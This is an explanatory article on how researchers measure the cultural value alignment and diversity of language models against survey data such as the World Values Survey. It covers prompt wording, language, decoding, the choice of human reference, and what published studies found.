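# Measuring cultural value diversity and value alignment in language models, and whether they are distinct

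## What the two properties are, and what it would mean for them to be distinct

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can fill in opinion surveys, including in the role of somebody else. A model asked to reply as a typical Nigerian or a typical Dane will choose among the options on religion, politics or family much as a respondent would. Some researchers collect such answers to find out how well a model represents the people of a country. Others want a cheap substitute for human respondents, or a group of simulated people from different countries who vote or deliberate together. Both need to compare the model's answers with those of real people, and they usually use the World Values Survey, a large international survey of values, to do so.

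An alignment score measures how closely a model's answers, given as a member of a culture, match those of real people from that culture. A diversity score measures how much the model's answers differ when it answers as members of different cultures. Most studies have reported only alignment. Two recent papers with overlapping authors argue for reporting both, but they describe the relation between the scores differently. *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) found almost no correlation between them, while *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) found that training that raised alignment sharply reduced diversity. These findings need not conflict, because "distinct" can mean several things.

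### One question asked twice

In a long-running World Values Survey question, respondents choose between saying that "most people can be trusted" and saying that one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. King's College London's *The state of social trust* (2023) gives the results for 24 countries. In China, 64% chose trust and 36% chose caution. In Brazil, 7% chose trust and 92% chose caution.

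Suppose a model answers the question once as a Brazilian respondent and once as a Chinese respondent. For simplicity, the alignment score is the share of the two answers that match the majority answer in that respondent's country, and the diversity score is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they are the same. Four outcomes are possible.

| Answer as a Brazilian | Answer as a Chinese respondent | Alignment score | Diversity score |
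|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Trust | 1 | 1 |
| Careful | Careful | 1/2 | 0 |
| Trust | Trust | 1/2 | 0 |
| Trust | Careful | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the answers differ as much as they can, and both are wrong. A low diversity score is not always a fault either. In Mexico 89% chose care, so a model that answers accurately as a Brazilian and as a Mexican gives the same answer twice and scores 0. A diversity score therefore means little without a comparison to the differences among real people, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a higher score alone does not indicate greater realism.

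One question is also a poor guide to a culture. Our World in Data's *When asked if most people can be trusted, responses vary significantly* cautions that respondents may have different ideas of trust. The order of the two countries also reverses on other items in the King's College London report, where Brazilians are more likely than Chinese respondents to trust people they meet for the first time (23% versus 13%) and people of another nationality (35% versus 17%). A model that had learned only to associate Chinese respondents with trust would do well on the first question and badly on the others. Studies therefore average over many items, 31 in *Aligned but Flattened* and 223 in *Beyond Alignment*.

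### How the model comes to its answer

The instruction in the example is a country prompt. It names a country and asks how a typical person from there would answer. A persona prompt adds traits such as age, sex, education and social class.

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose that, for the Chinese respondent, it gives "trust" 70% and "careful" 30%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so the answer is always "trust". Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so about three in ten answers will be "careful". A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 sampling is equivalent to greedy decoding.

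Unlike prompts and decoding, fine-tuning changes the model itself. It continues the model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which in this field are often real people's survey answers. Fine-tuning is one form of post-training, which is any training after the initial training on text. Post-training also includes instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of the model's answers to adjust it.

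### Where the measurements came from

Two studies in 2023 developed the method. One of them, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans to nine models and compared their answers with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it. When the models answered without being told to answer as anyone in particular, they matched the public on most topics about as closely as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Telling them to answer as a member of a given group brought most models closer to that group, but only modestly.

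*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to other countries, using 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey. When the prompt didn't name a country, the one model studied gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Adding "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" moved the answers towards those of the named country, but translating the questions into that country's language did not.

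Both studies compared models with people, but such a comparison can miss whether a model distinguishes between countries. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models' answers for all countries were close together, near the middle of the scale on nearly all of the six cultural dimensions. An answer near the middle is never very far from anyone's, so a model can score fairly well on alignment for every country while giving them all similar answers. The study concluded that comparison with human answers was insufficient on its own.

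*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) offers more abstract terms for how a single model could serve people with different values. A model has steerable pluralism if it answers faithfully from whatever perspective it is asked to adopt. It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a given population does. For China, it would answer "trust" 64% of the time. (The paper also defines Overton pluralism, which means presenting all the reasonable answers together.) Cultural alignment falls somewhere between the first two. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as steerable pluralism, but lists the question sets from the two 2023 studies as widely used tests of distributional pluralism. Which one it is closer to depends largely on whether the model is compared with a single typical human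 answer or with the full distribution of human answers. Neither definition mentions differences between cultures, but a model that satisfied either one exactly for every country would also reproduce those differences.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that "alignment" has no shared definition. They list uses that range from matching people's wants, intents or stated preferences to preventing far-off catastrophes. Research on culture uses the term in two conflicting senses.

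One of the two properties is value alignment, which is how closely a model matches a culture. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour reflects common beliefs within that culture about what is desirable and proper. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) instead describes it as reproducing a population's distribution of stances. The paper notes that some Danes oppose abortion but that the issue divides Denmark much less than it divides the United States, and a model should reproduce that pattern. Under both definitions, alignment is relative to a group. As Santurkar and colleagues observe, no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

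The other meaning of "alignment" is the training that makes a model helpful and safe. Sorensen and colleagues use the word this way when they suggest that current alignment techniques may reduce distributional pluralism. So does Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, who blames "alignment training" for compressing the answers given for each group. Santurkar and colleagues found that tuning on human feedback, which developers intended to bring models closer to people, moved the models' opinions further from those of the US public. With both meanings in use, that result could roughly be described as alignment lowering alignment. Using "alignment" only for the match with people's answers, and "post-training" for the training, avoids this confusion.

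### Three kinds of diversity

"Diversity" can refer to differences between cultures or within one. On the trust question, a Brazilian and a Chinese respondent chosen at random disagree about 61% of the time, while two Chinese respondents disagree 46% of the time and two Brazilians 13%. The diversity score concerns the difference between cultures. The last two figures concern within-culture diversity, the spread of answers among people, or simulated people, of one culture.

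A simulation can preserve the differences between countries while losing the variation within them. Ziaei calculated how well a simulation would do if it always gave each country's most common answer. On six World Values Survey questions in twelve countries, this rule matched 63.2% of individual respondents (scored on the same data that supplied the common answers), while the best of 16 language models matched 57.9%. The rule would still distinguish Brazil from China, because their most common answers differ. But it would have no spread within a country, so it would leave out the 36% of Chinese respondents who chose care.

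Language models show the same tendency. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, found model answers less diverse than human ones for every demographic group and question type they examined. The difference can be large. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model to answer as a Russian about sex between unmarried adults, it put 73.9% of its probability on "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% on "morally acceptable". Among real Russians, the shares were about 31% and 42%.

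Language models may also exaggerate differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured how much of the variation in answers is explained by a respondent's group. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but it explained up to about 67% among simulated ones. This share can rise just because answers vary less within each group, but the gaps between groups were also two to four times too wide. This seems to conflict with *Beyond Alignment*, which found that all 18 models differed less from culture to culture than people do. Part of the explanation may be that Xu and colleagues represent each country by its majority answer, which makes some human differences look larger. For example, Brazil and China are 57 percentage points apart in their trust, but their majority answers are opposites. The two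 studies also used different models and questions, and neither result disproves the other.

The third kind is random variation, which has nothing to do with culture. With sampling, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. To measure this, Xu and colleagues told all five members of a simulated group that they were Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 100, the diversity score of these groups still ranged from 4.6 to 15.2 across nine models. With five different cultures, the 18 models in the main experiment scored between 20.4 and 36.1. The all-Chinese score is a noise floor, and random variation may account for a good part of some reported diversity.

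Greedy decoding removes sampling randomness, but a model's answers can still depend on trivial features of the question. Khan and colleagues found that, at temperature 0, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the full text often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Such inconsistency also makes alignment scores harder to interpret. Rystrøm and colleagues note that an apparent gain in alignment may only mean that a model has become more consistent.

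### Four senses of "distinct"

The two properties differ by definition. The alignment score compares simulated respondents with people, while the diversity score compares simulated respondents with each other and uses no human data. Xu and colleagues start from this difference. Nobody disputes it, but it doesn't show whether one score predicts the other. Height and weight also have different definitions, and one still predicts the other fairly well.

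**Arithmetically**, the two scores are distinct if the value of one does not determine the value of the other. On the single trust question, alignment does determine diversity, because each alignment score in the table occurs with only one diversity score. With a second question on which the two majorities are opposed, the same alignment score can occur with different diversity scores. A model that gets both countries right on one question and both wrong on the other has an alignment score of 1/2 and a diversity score of 1. A model that gives both countries the same answer on each question also has an alignment score of 1/2, but its diversity score is 0. Perfect alignment still fixes diversity, since a model that matches every culture's reference must reproduce the differences between the references. The scores can therefore vary separately, but only within limits, so Xu and colleagues, who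 write that the two properties "can vary independently", do not contradict Zhang and colleagues, who build both scores from one similarity function and write that they are "not independent objectives".

Models with higher alignment scores may also tend to have higher or lower diversity scores. Finding out requires measuring existing models, because the arithmetic of the scores doesn't determine the answer. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Xu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.12 across 18 models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to 0.37, which is consistent with a moderate relation in either direction. Zhang and colleagues report −0.91 across six models that had not yet received cultural fine-tuning.

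Finally, the properties are distinct under intervention if some change to a model moves one without the other, or moves them in opposite directions. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their six models on survey answers, alignment rose in all of them, while diversity fell from at least 17.5 to below 11 (the figure for people is 37.9). They call this loss cultural flattening. Such a result counts against treating the scores as two measures of one property, but equally against calling them unrelated, because a change that reliably raises one and lowers the other suggests some connection between them.

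None of these senses concerns which values a model ought to have. Santurkar and colleagues intended their measures to show whose opinions a model reflects, and advised against optimising them indiscriminately, because a closer match with a group that holds racist views is not an improvement. Sorensen and colleagues also leave open whom or what a model should be aligned to. A model that answers "careful" for 92 of 100 simulated Brazilians roughly matches the survey, but even if both scores were perfect, they would not settle whether an assistant used in Brazil should advise people to be wary of one another.

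## Choosing the survey and the human answers to compare with

Before questioning a model, a researcher has to choose a survey and decide what counts as a country's answer. Both choices affect the alignment score and the human figure needed to interpret a diversity score.

### The World Values Survey

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies that used standardised surveys to evaluate language models. Nine of them used the World Values Survey (WVS), the most common choice. Recent work mostly relies on its seventh wave, which ran interviews from 2017 to 2022. *WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) reports 94,728 respondents in 64 countries or territories for that wave. Everyone received the same 290 questions, 259 on values and opinions and 31 on the respondent's background, such as age, religion and income.

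Papers report different numbers of countries for this wave, partly because the survey kept adding data. Xu and colleagues give 57, while Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, give 66. The last update, in April 2024, added India (surveyed in 2023) and Uzbekistan, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*.

According to its documentation, the World Values Survey required national teams to reach an effective sample of 1,200 adults in most countries, 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people, and at least 1,500 in large and diverse countries such as China and Brazil. Teams also had to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. Most teams interviewed people face to face, but those in Canada, Australia and the Netherlands used questionnaires that people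 filled in themselves. People may answer sensitive questions differently in front of an interviewer, so some of the difference between answers from Canada and Nigeria, for example, could come from how the survey was conducted.

The survey also asks far more questions about some subjects than others. *ACE-Align* (2026) sorts 239 of the value questions by topic: 61 concern politics, 36 trust and membership of organisations, and 12 religion. A study that weights all questions equally therefore gives politics about five times the weight of religion.

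### Other sources of human answers

The WVS grew out of the European Values Study, and researchers can merge the two into the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine 466 national surveys from 118 countries and territories between 1981 and 2022. The Inglehart–Welzel map uses data from both surveys to place each country on two axes. One runs from traditional values (religion, obedience to authority, traditional family norms) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, gender equality, participation). *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) calculates a country's position from ten indicators, including national pride and the qualities that people want children to learn. It standardises the answers and averages them on each axis. The map is good for following a country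 over decades, but countries that are close together on it can still disagree about matters that the ten indicators leave out.

Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which came out of research on work-related values, also summarizes a country in a few numbers, such as an individualism score. Three of the studies in Libovický's list used Hofstede's work. The module suits comparisons of national averages, but national scores alone don't show how people within a country differ.

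The European Social Survey includes a short version of a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each of its 21 items describes a fictional person, and respondents say how much that person is like them. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) gives two reasons for preferring this survey to the WVS. The first is comparability between countries. If people in two countries understand a question differently, or use its scale differently, a gap in their answers may not reflect a gap in values. The paper cites research that found the WVS value scales comparable mainly among advanced post-industrial democracies, and other research with better results for Schwartz's items. The second reason is contamination, since models' training text probably includes the WVS questions and results, along with papers that test models on them. A model could then score well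 by recalling published results, and its score would be a poor guide to how it would do on new questions. The European survey has run since 2002 and is also public, so switching to it probably reduces this problem without removing it.

Pew Research Center's global surveys cover a broad range of topics, including current affairs as well as values. Durmus and colleagues combined Pew and WVS questions in GlobalOpinionQA, the collection of 2,556 items mentioned earlier. Pew doesn't ask every question in every country, so any two countries share only some of the items, which makes the collection less convenient for measuring differences between countries.

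WorldValuesBench, the dataset that Zhao and colleagues built from WVS wave 7, is meant for persona prompts. Each of its more than 20 million examples pairs a value question and a respondent's background with the answer that person gave. Researchers can describe the respondent using 42 background questions rather than by country alone.

### Which questions studies keep

Studies that use the same wave of the WVS still ask models very different sets of questions.

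| Study | Questions kept | What the study left out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 239 | Questions without an ordered scale, specific to a region, or dependent on another question |
| Xu and colleagues | 223 | 37 questions about specifics of daily life |
| Liu and colleagues | 144 | Questions that call for actual experience or objective answers |
| Libovický | 143 | Questions about income, health or personal experience, or missing from one of three language versions |
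| Daryani and colleagues | 10 | Everything except the indicators for the Inglehart–Welzel map |

Zhang and colleagues used 31 questions in *Aligned but Flattened*, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) used 101. Comparisons over time further reduce the number of usable questions. Liu and colleagues found 75 suitable questions shared by waves 5, 6 and 7, but only 48 when they added wave 4.

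Most of these exclusions have a practical reason, since a model has no income and may refuse to describe its health. Libovický also reworded questions to avoid refusals, for example by replacing "your life" with "human life". But the human answers still refer to the respondent's own life. Someone who doesn't consider religion important in their own life may well think it important in human life, so a model could give an accurate answer to the new question that differs from the survey result.

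Dropping the questions that models refuse can remove sensitive questions, which are plausibly among those on which countries differ most. People, and models, may then look more alike across cultures than they are. Wightman and colleagues had to exclude eight questions that at least one of their models never answered. Most were about controversial topics or specific institutions, and four were also the ones that human respondents skipped most often. Human answers to the WVS have similar gaps, which Daryani and colleagues report are concentrated in politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. They kept countries with such gaps because excluding them would have biased the sample.

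For the same reason, diversity scores from different studies can't be compared. Xu and colleagues report a human diversity score of 44.1 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Zhang and colleagues report 37.9, but they used different questions.

### Four ways to represent a country's answers

With the questions settled, there are four common ways to turn a country's responses into a human reference.

- The **majority answer** is the option that most people chose, whether or not more than half of them did. Xu and colleagues use it because their prompt asks for typical answers.
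- The **mean** averages the answers as numbers. Daryani and colleagues use it for the map, and Libovický for one of his measures.
- The **full distribution** records the share of people who chose each option. Liu and colleagues compare it with percentages that the model states for each option.
- **Single respondents** keep each person's answers separate. Wightman and colleagues score every respondent individually, and WorldValuesBench has the data in this form.

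The choice matters most when a country's opinions are spread out. Suppose a question asks how justifiable something is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In country A, 16% of people choose 1 and 14% choose 10. In country B, 14% choose 1 and 16% choose 10. In both countries, options 2 to 9 get 8%, 8%, 9%, 10%, 10%, 9%, 8% and 8%.

| Human reference | Country A | Country B | Difference between the countries |
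|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 1 | 10 | 9 points, the full width of the scale |
| Mean | 5.41 | 5.59 | 0.18 points |
| Full distribution | 16% at 1, 14% at 10 | 14% at 1, 16% at 10 | 2% of people would have to change their answer |
| Single respondents | Two people differ by 3.53 points on average | Two people differ by 3.53 points on average | One person from each country differ by 3.54 points on average |

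The countries are almost identical by three of the references but at opposite ends of the scale by the majority answer. The majority answers are also unstable. With 1,200 respondents, sampling error alone would reverse a true two-percentage-point lead of one end of the scale over the other about one time in ten. Such a question can also have a large effect on a score. Xu and colleagues square the differences before combining them, so a nine-point gap counts as much as 81 one-point gaps.

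Majority answers can also hide differences. If 51% of people in one country and 92% in another choose caution on the trust question, both countries have the same majority answer. But exaggeration seems to be the larger effect, judging by published figures. Libovický compared six countries by their mean answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The mean squared difference was 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom, the closest pair, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the most distant. Taking square roots gives typical gaps of about a tenth and a quarter of the scale. Xu and colleagues calculated their human figure of 44.1 in a similar way, but from majority answers. It corresponds to a typical gap of 44% of the scale, averaged over all pairs of Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The two studies cover different countries and questions, but the average gap in Xu and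 colleagues' study is still much larger than the largest gap in Libovický's.

Some of the shortfall in diversity that Xu and colleagues report may therefore come from the reference rather than the models. They acknowledge that a single model answer and a majority taken over a large sample may not be strictly comparable. Daryani and colleagues, who used means, found much less compression. They measured how widely four models spread 40 countries along each axis of the map, and in five of the eight cases the spread did not differ significantly from the real one. The clearest exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose spread on the traditional–secular axis was 65% of the real one. The two studies also used different models, questions and methods of collecting answers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reference.

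Comparing means also has a weakness, because a country of moderates and a country split evenly between 1 and 10 can both have a mean of 5.5. The full distribution distinguishes the two, but it still treats each question separately. Libovický points out that opinions on different questions are linked. People who want a stronger role for religion may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Only individual respondents' answers preserve such links. In his tests, a small Mistral model came about as close to the American means as one Western country comes to another, but the links between its answers differed more from the Americans' (1.62 on his measure) than those of any two human populations he compared differed from each other (at most 0.95).

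Single respondents are the hardest reference to match, because people with the same background often disagree and no model can match them all. When a prompt asks for the typical answer in a country, the mean is usually safer to compare with than the majority answer if opinions are spread out, but the majority answer is adequate if most people agree. A simulated population needs to be compared with the full distribution of answers, and also with single respondents if it matters how a person's answers to different questions are related.

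### Country as a stand-in for culture

These references usually describe countries, although the scores are meant to measure cultures. The WVS samples the people who live in a place, regardless of their citizenship or language, so its "Canadian" answer combines the answers of English and French speakers. It also has separate samples for some places that are not states, including Hong Kong, Macao and Northern Ireland.

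Social scientists disagree about how well countries capture differences in values. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz (2011), who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues (2021), who defend nations as powerful cultural units. Wightman and colleagues asked ten commercial models 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each and without naming a country, and took each model's most frequent answer to each question. They then scored how closely the answers of each of 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel matched each model's, and calculated how much of the variation in these alignment scores they could predict from the respondent's country.

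Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. This was about as much as, or more than, 15 social and demographic traits explained together, including education, income and religion. The differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country a similar social make-up, so country was not merely a proxy for those traits. Country and all 15 traits together explained between 27.8% and 42.8% of the variation, depending on the model. Country is therefore an informative label, but even a detailed persona leaves more than half of the variation between individuals unexplained.

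The result also depends on the questions. On Schwartz's 21 items alone, country explained much less for most of the models, and for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models it explained much less than the traits did. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to the broader set of questions, which includes opinions on public issues, may partly reflect a country's political climate and media. A survey with mostly political questions may therefore show larger differences between countries than one about personal values, even with the same respondents.

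These percentages describe variation in alignment, not in values. Suppose a model answers 3 on a five-point question, everyone in one country answers 1 and everyone in another answers 5. Everyone is equally far from the model, so country would explain none of the variation in alignment, although it would explain all of the variation in the answers. This may partly explain the low figure for Mistral Large, which tends to answer at the middle of the scale. It can't be the whole reason, because Claude Opus 4.7 has the same tendency and a higher figure. The study also covers mainly Europe, and country could well explain more in the WVS, which includes places as different as Germany, Nigeria and Japan.

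### How old the answers are

Most of the answers in WVS wave 7 are now between four and nine years old, and some date from the Covid-19 pandemic. Wave 8 began in January 2024 and is due to end in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. In the United Kingdom, the Policy Institute at King's announced funding for fieldwork in 2026 in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. The Greek research organisation diaNEOsis has already published national results from 2025, but there is no international dataset yet. In July 2026, the newest wave on the World Values Survey's download page, *WVS Wave 7 (2017-2022)*, was still the seventh.

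Old survey answers could distort an alignment score in either direction. If a country has changed since its last survey, a model that describes its current values will lose points, while one that describes its values at the time of the survey will gain them. To look for outdated descriptions, Daryani and colleagues asked four models (Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8) about 40 countries without giving a year. They placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map and compared them with each country's positions in waves 4 to 7, which go back to about 1999.

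The models located countries fairly well. On average, their placements were between 0.15 and 0.24 units from a country's latest position, while a typical country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. However, an earlier survey wave often fitted better than the latest one, which was the best match for only 36% of countries with Claude, 42% with GPT, and about 57% with Gemini and Qwen. On average, the best-fitting wave was 7.0 years older than the latest one for Claude, 6.0 for GPT, 4.7 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini.

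These lags are probably too high. A model's best-fitting wave can't be later than the latest one, so random error in the model's placement can only raise the average lag. The placement errors are also large compared with how far some countries moved. Liu and colleagues found that models matched wave 7 better than waves 5 and 6, but Daryani and colleagues note that this was only for five countries that the models already matched well.

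Models also underestimate change in a test that doesn't require choosing a best-fitting wave. When Daryani and colleagues named the year of each survey in the prompt, the models' answers for a country generally moved in the right direction but not far enough. In the ten countries with a clear trend, the models reproduced between 45% and 68% of the real movement. Six other countries, including Japan and India, had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in only 4 of 24 cases. The answers were no closer to the latest survey when the prompt named its year than when it named only the country.

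A model whose answers lag behind changes in people's values will probably match wave 8 less closely than wave 7, at least in countries where people's answers have changed since the last survey. The new data will also help avoid contamination, because a model trained before their release can't have learned the results.

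## Getting survey answers from a model

A model's answer to a survey question can depend on whether researchers name a country or describe a whole person, which language they use, whether they have the model reason before answering, and how they get the answer from its probabilities. These choices affect both the diversity and alignment scores, and a change that improves one can worsen the other.

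### Whom the model answers as

If a prompt names no culture, the model gives its default answer. Default answers can show whose values a model resembles, but one set of them can't produce a diversity score. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, found that models without an assigned perspective switched between answering as humans and answering as AI systems. When asked how important leisure time was, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes chose "not at all important", with the explanation that an AI doesn't need leisure.

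A minimal country prompt adds only a nationality. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn told the model to reply from the perspective of, say, an American person, then gave the question with a numbered scale and asked for a number without an explanation. They also review a persona study by AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in which each prompt specified a social class, region, sex, age, level of education and marital status. The model might have to answer as a married, middle-class, 45-year-old woman who lives in Cairo and finished secondary school.

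With a country prompt, researchers can ask only for a typical answer. Personas can represent different people in the same country, so researchers can use them to measure within-culture diversity and to compare the model with individual respondents. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that personas improved alignment for people from underrepresented backgrounds. But Beck and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models and found that demographic details could change many answers without reliably making them more accurate.

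Personas also restore only some of the variation among people. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built Re³Culture, a dataset of the values of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*. Cultural and demographic role-play brought models closer to these people, but the simulated demographic groups still differed less from each other than the real ones did. In nearly all the cultures, the simulations were also closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what they valued themselves. The models may have learned more about how a culture is perceived than about what its members value.

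### How to word a country prompt

A minimal country prompt can take several forms. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, from July 2026, compared three of these forms with a prompt that named no country. The researchers asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of language and country, with prompts in the local language. They collected one answer for each combination of model, question and prompt, for a total of 21,008.

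The table gives the average gain for each wording. Gain is how much closer the answers are to the human distribution than the model's answer to the English question with no country named. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative gain means the answers moved farther from the human distribution.

| Wording, in its English version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
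| No country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from [country]" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from [country]" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a forecast about somebody else worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three country prompts. The difference between the last two rows matters when comparing studies because many papers treat role-play and forecasting as the same task.

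These gains are small compared with how much the answers changed. The forecasting prompt moved the answers by 0.209 to 0.261 on the same scale, but brought them at most 0.075 closer to people's. Part of the discrepancy comes from comparing a single answer with a full distribution. On the trust question, for example, 64% of Chinese respondents choose "trust". A model that correctly switches from "careful" to "trust" has changed its answer completely, a shift of 1, but its distance from the Chinese distribution falls by only 0.28, from 0.64 to 0.36.

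But some of the movement was in the wrong direction. Qwen's forecasts for Great Britain, Canada and the United States were further from the survey than its default answers. The other models gained less in these countries than in most others. The largest gains came in countries whose values differ clearly from the models' defaults, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. All four models did well on religion and worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for instance, failed to predict that trust in institutions is well above average in China. A study that compares very different countries, or asks a lot about religion, will probably make a model look better at telling cultures apart than a study of more similar countries or other topics would.

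### Prompt language

The country prompts in the July 2026 study were all in the local language, so it can't show whether English would have worked better. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested this directly by giving ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24 items from Hofstede's survey and 39 from the World Values Survey. They used 11 languages, each matched to one country (Arabic stood for Egypt in one survey and for the Arab countries together in the other).

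They measured the correlation, across countries, between the models' average answers and people's. They also measured how much the models' answers varied between countries, by dividing the standard deviation of the country averages by their mean.

| Prompt | Correlation with people (Hofstede) | Variation between countries (Hofstede) | Correlation with people (WVS) | Variation between countries (WVS) |
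|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Local language, named nationality | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| English, named nationality | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Changing only the language made the answers vary about as much as naming a nationality in English did, but the variation had much less to do with real differences between countries. On the Hofstede items, the prompt with the most accurate answers also produced the least variation. A researcher who looked only at diversity would have chosen the local-language prompts, and one who looked only at the correlation would have chosen English. (The columns don't cover exactly the same material: the Hofstede correlations use six combined dimensions, and the WVS correlations leave out 16 items with little variation.)

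A high correlation across countries can also hide a strong bias, because it doesn't measure how far the model's answers are from people's overall. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn therefore also compared the pattern of answers across questions, one country at a time. When the models answered in English as an Indian person, their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of real Indians and 0.67 with those of Germans. Prompting in Hindi raised the correlation with Indians to 0.33, but the answers were still closer to those of Germans. Across countries, the models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

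It isn't clear why the local language doesn't help more. Differences in translation may be part of the reason. The survey's German version describes "having casual sex" as sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, while the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage. But the human respondents answered those translations too, so using them should make the comparison fairer. The reason may also be that models hold much of their knowledge about other cultures in English and from an outsider's point of view, a possibility Bulté and Rigouts Terryn draw from earlier research.

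Using a model built for the local language didn't solve the problem in the July 2026 study. With the forecasting prompt, the answers of Jais-2-8B, an Arabic-focused model, moved slightly away from those of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while the answers of all four larger general models moved closer. Jais's smaller size could explain the result.

### Reasoning first, and drawing the answer

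A prompt can ask for only a number, or for step-by-step reasoning followed by a number. Researchers can then use greedy decoding or sample the answer one or more times. Libovický tested all four combinations on four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He asked each model 143 questions in English, German and Czech without naming a country, and compared the answers with survey data from the United States, the United Kingdom, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so a sampled conversation could be treated as one respondent.

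His main measure is the mean squared difference between the model's answers and the human averages, with every question rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Lower is closer. These are the results for the English questions and American respondents:

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
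| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Americans and Iranians differ by 0.046 on this measure. When Mistral reasoned before answering, its distance from Americans was 0.188 under greedy decoding, about four times that of Iranians, but 0.022 under sampling, which is closer than Iranians are. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether its values are American if one used greedy decoding and the other used sampling.

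Sampling gave the closer match in all eight comparisons. One reason is that greedy decoding doesn't necessarily produce a typical text. When the model reasons before answering, greedy decoding bases the answer on a single line of argument, which may be unusual for that model.

Another reason is that the average of many samples can fall between two options, as human averages do, while a greedy answer must be one of the options. If human averages were spread evenly between the options and a model always picked the nearest one, its mean squared difference would still be about 0.009 on four-point questions and 0.083 on yes/no questions. Even the larger figure is only half of Mistral's improvement, so rounding can't be the whole explanation.

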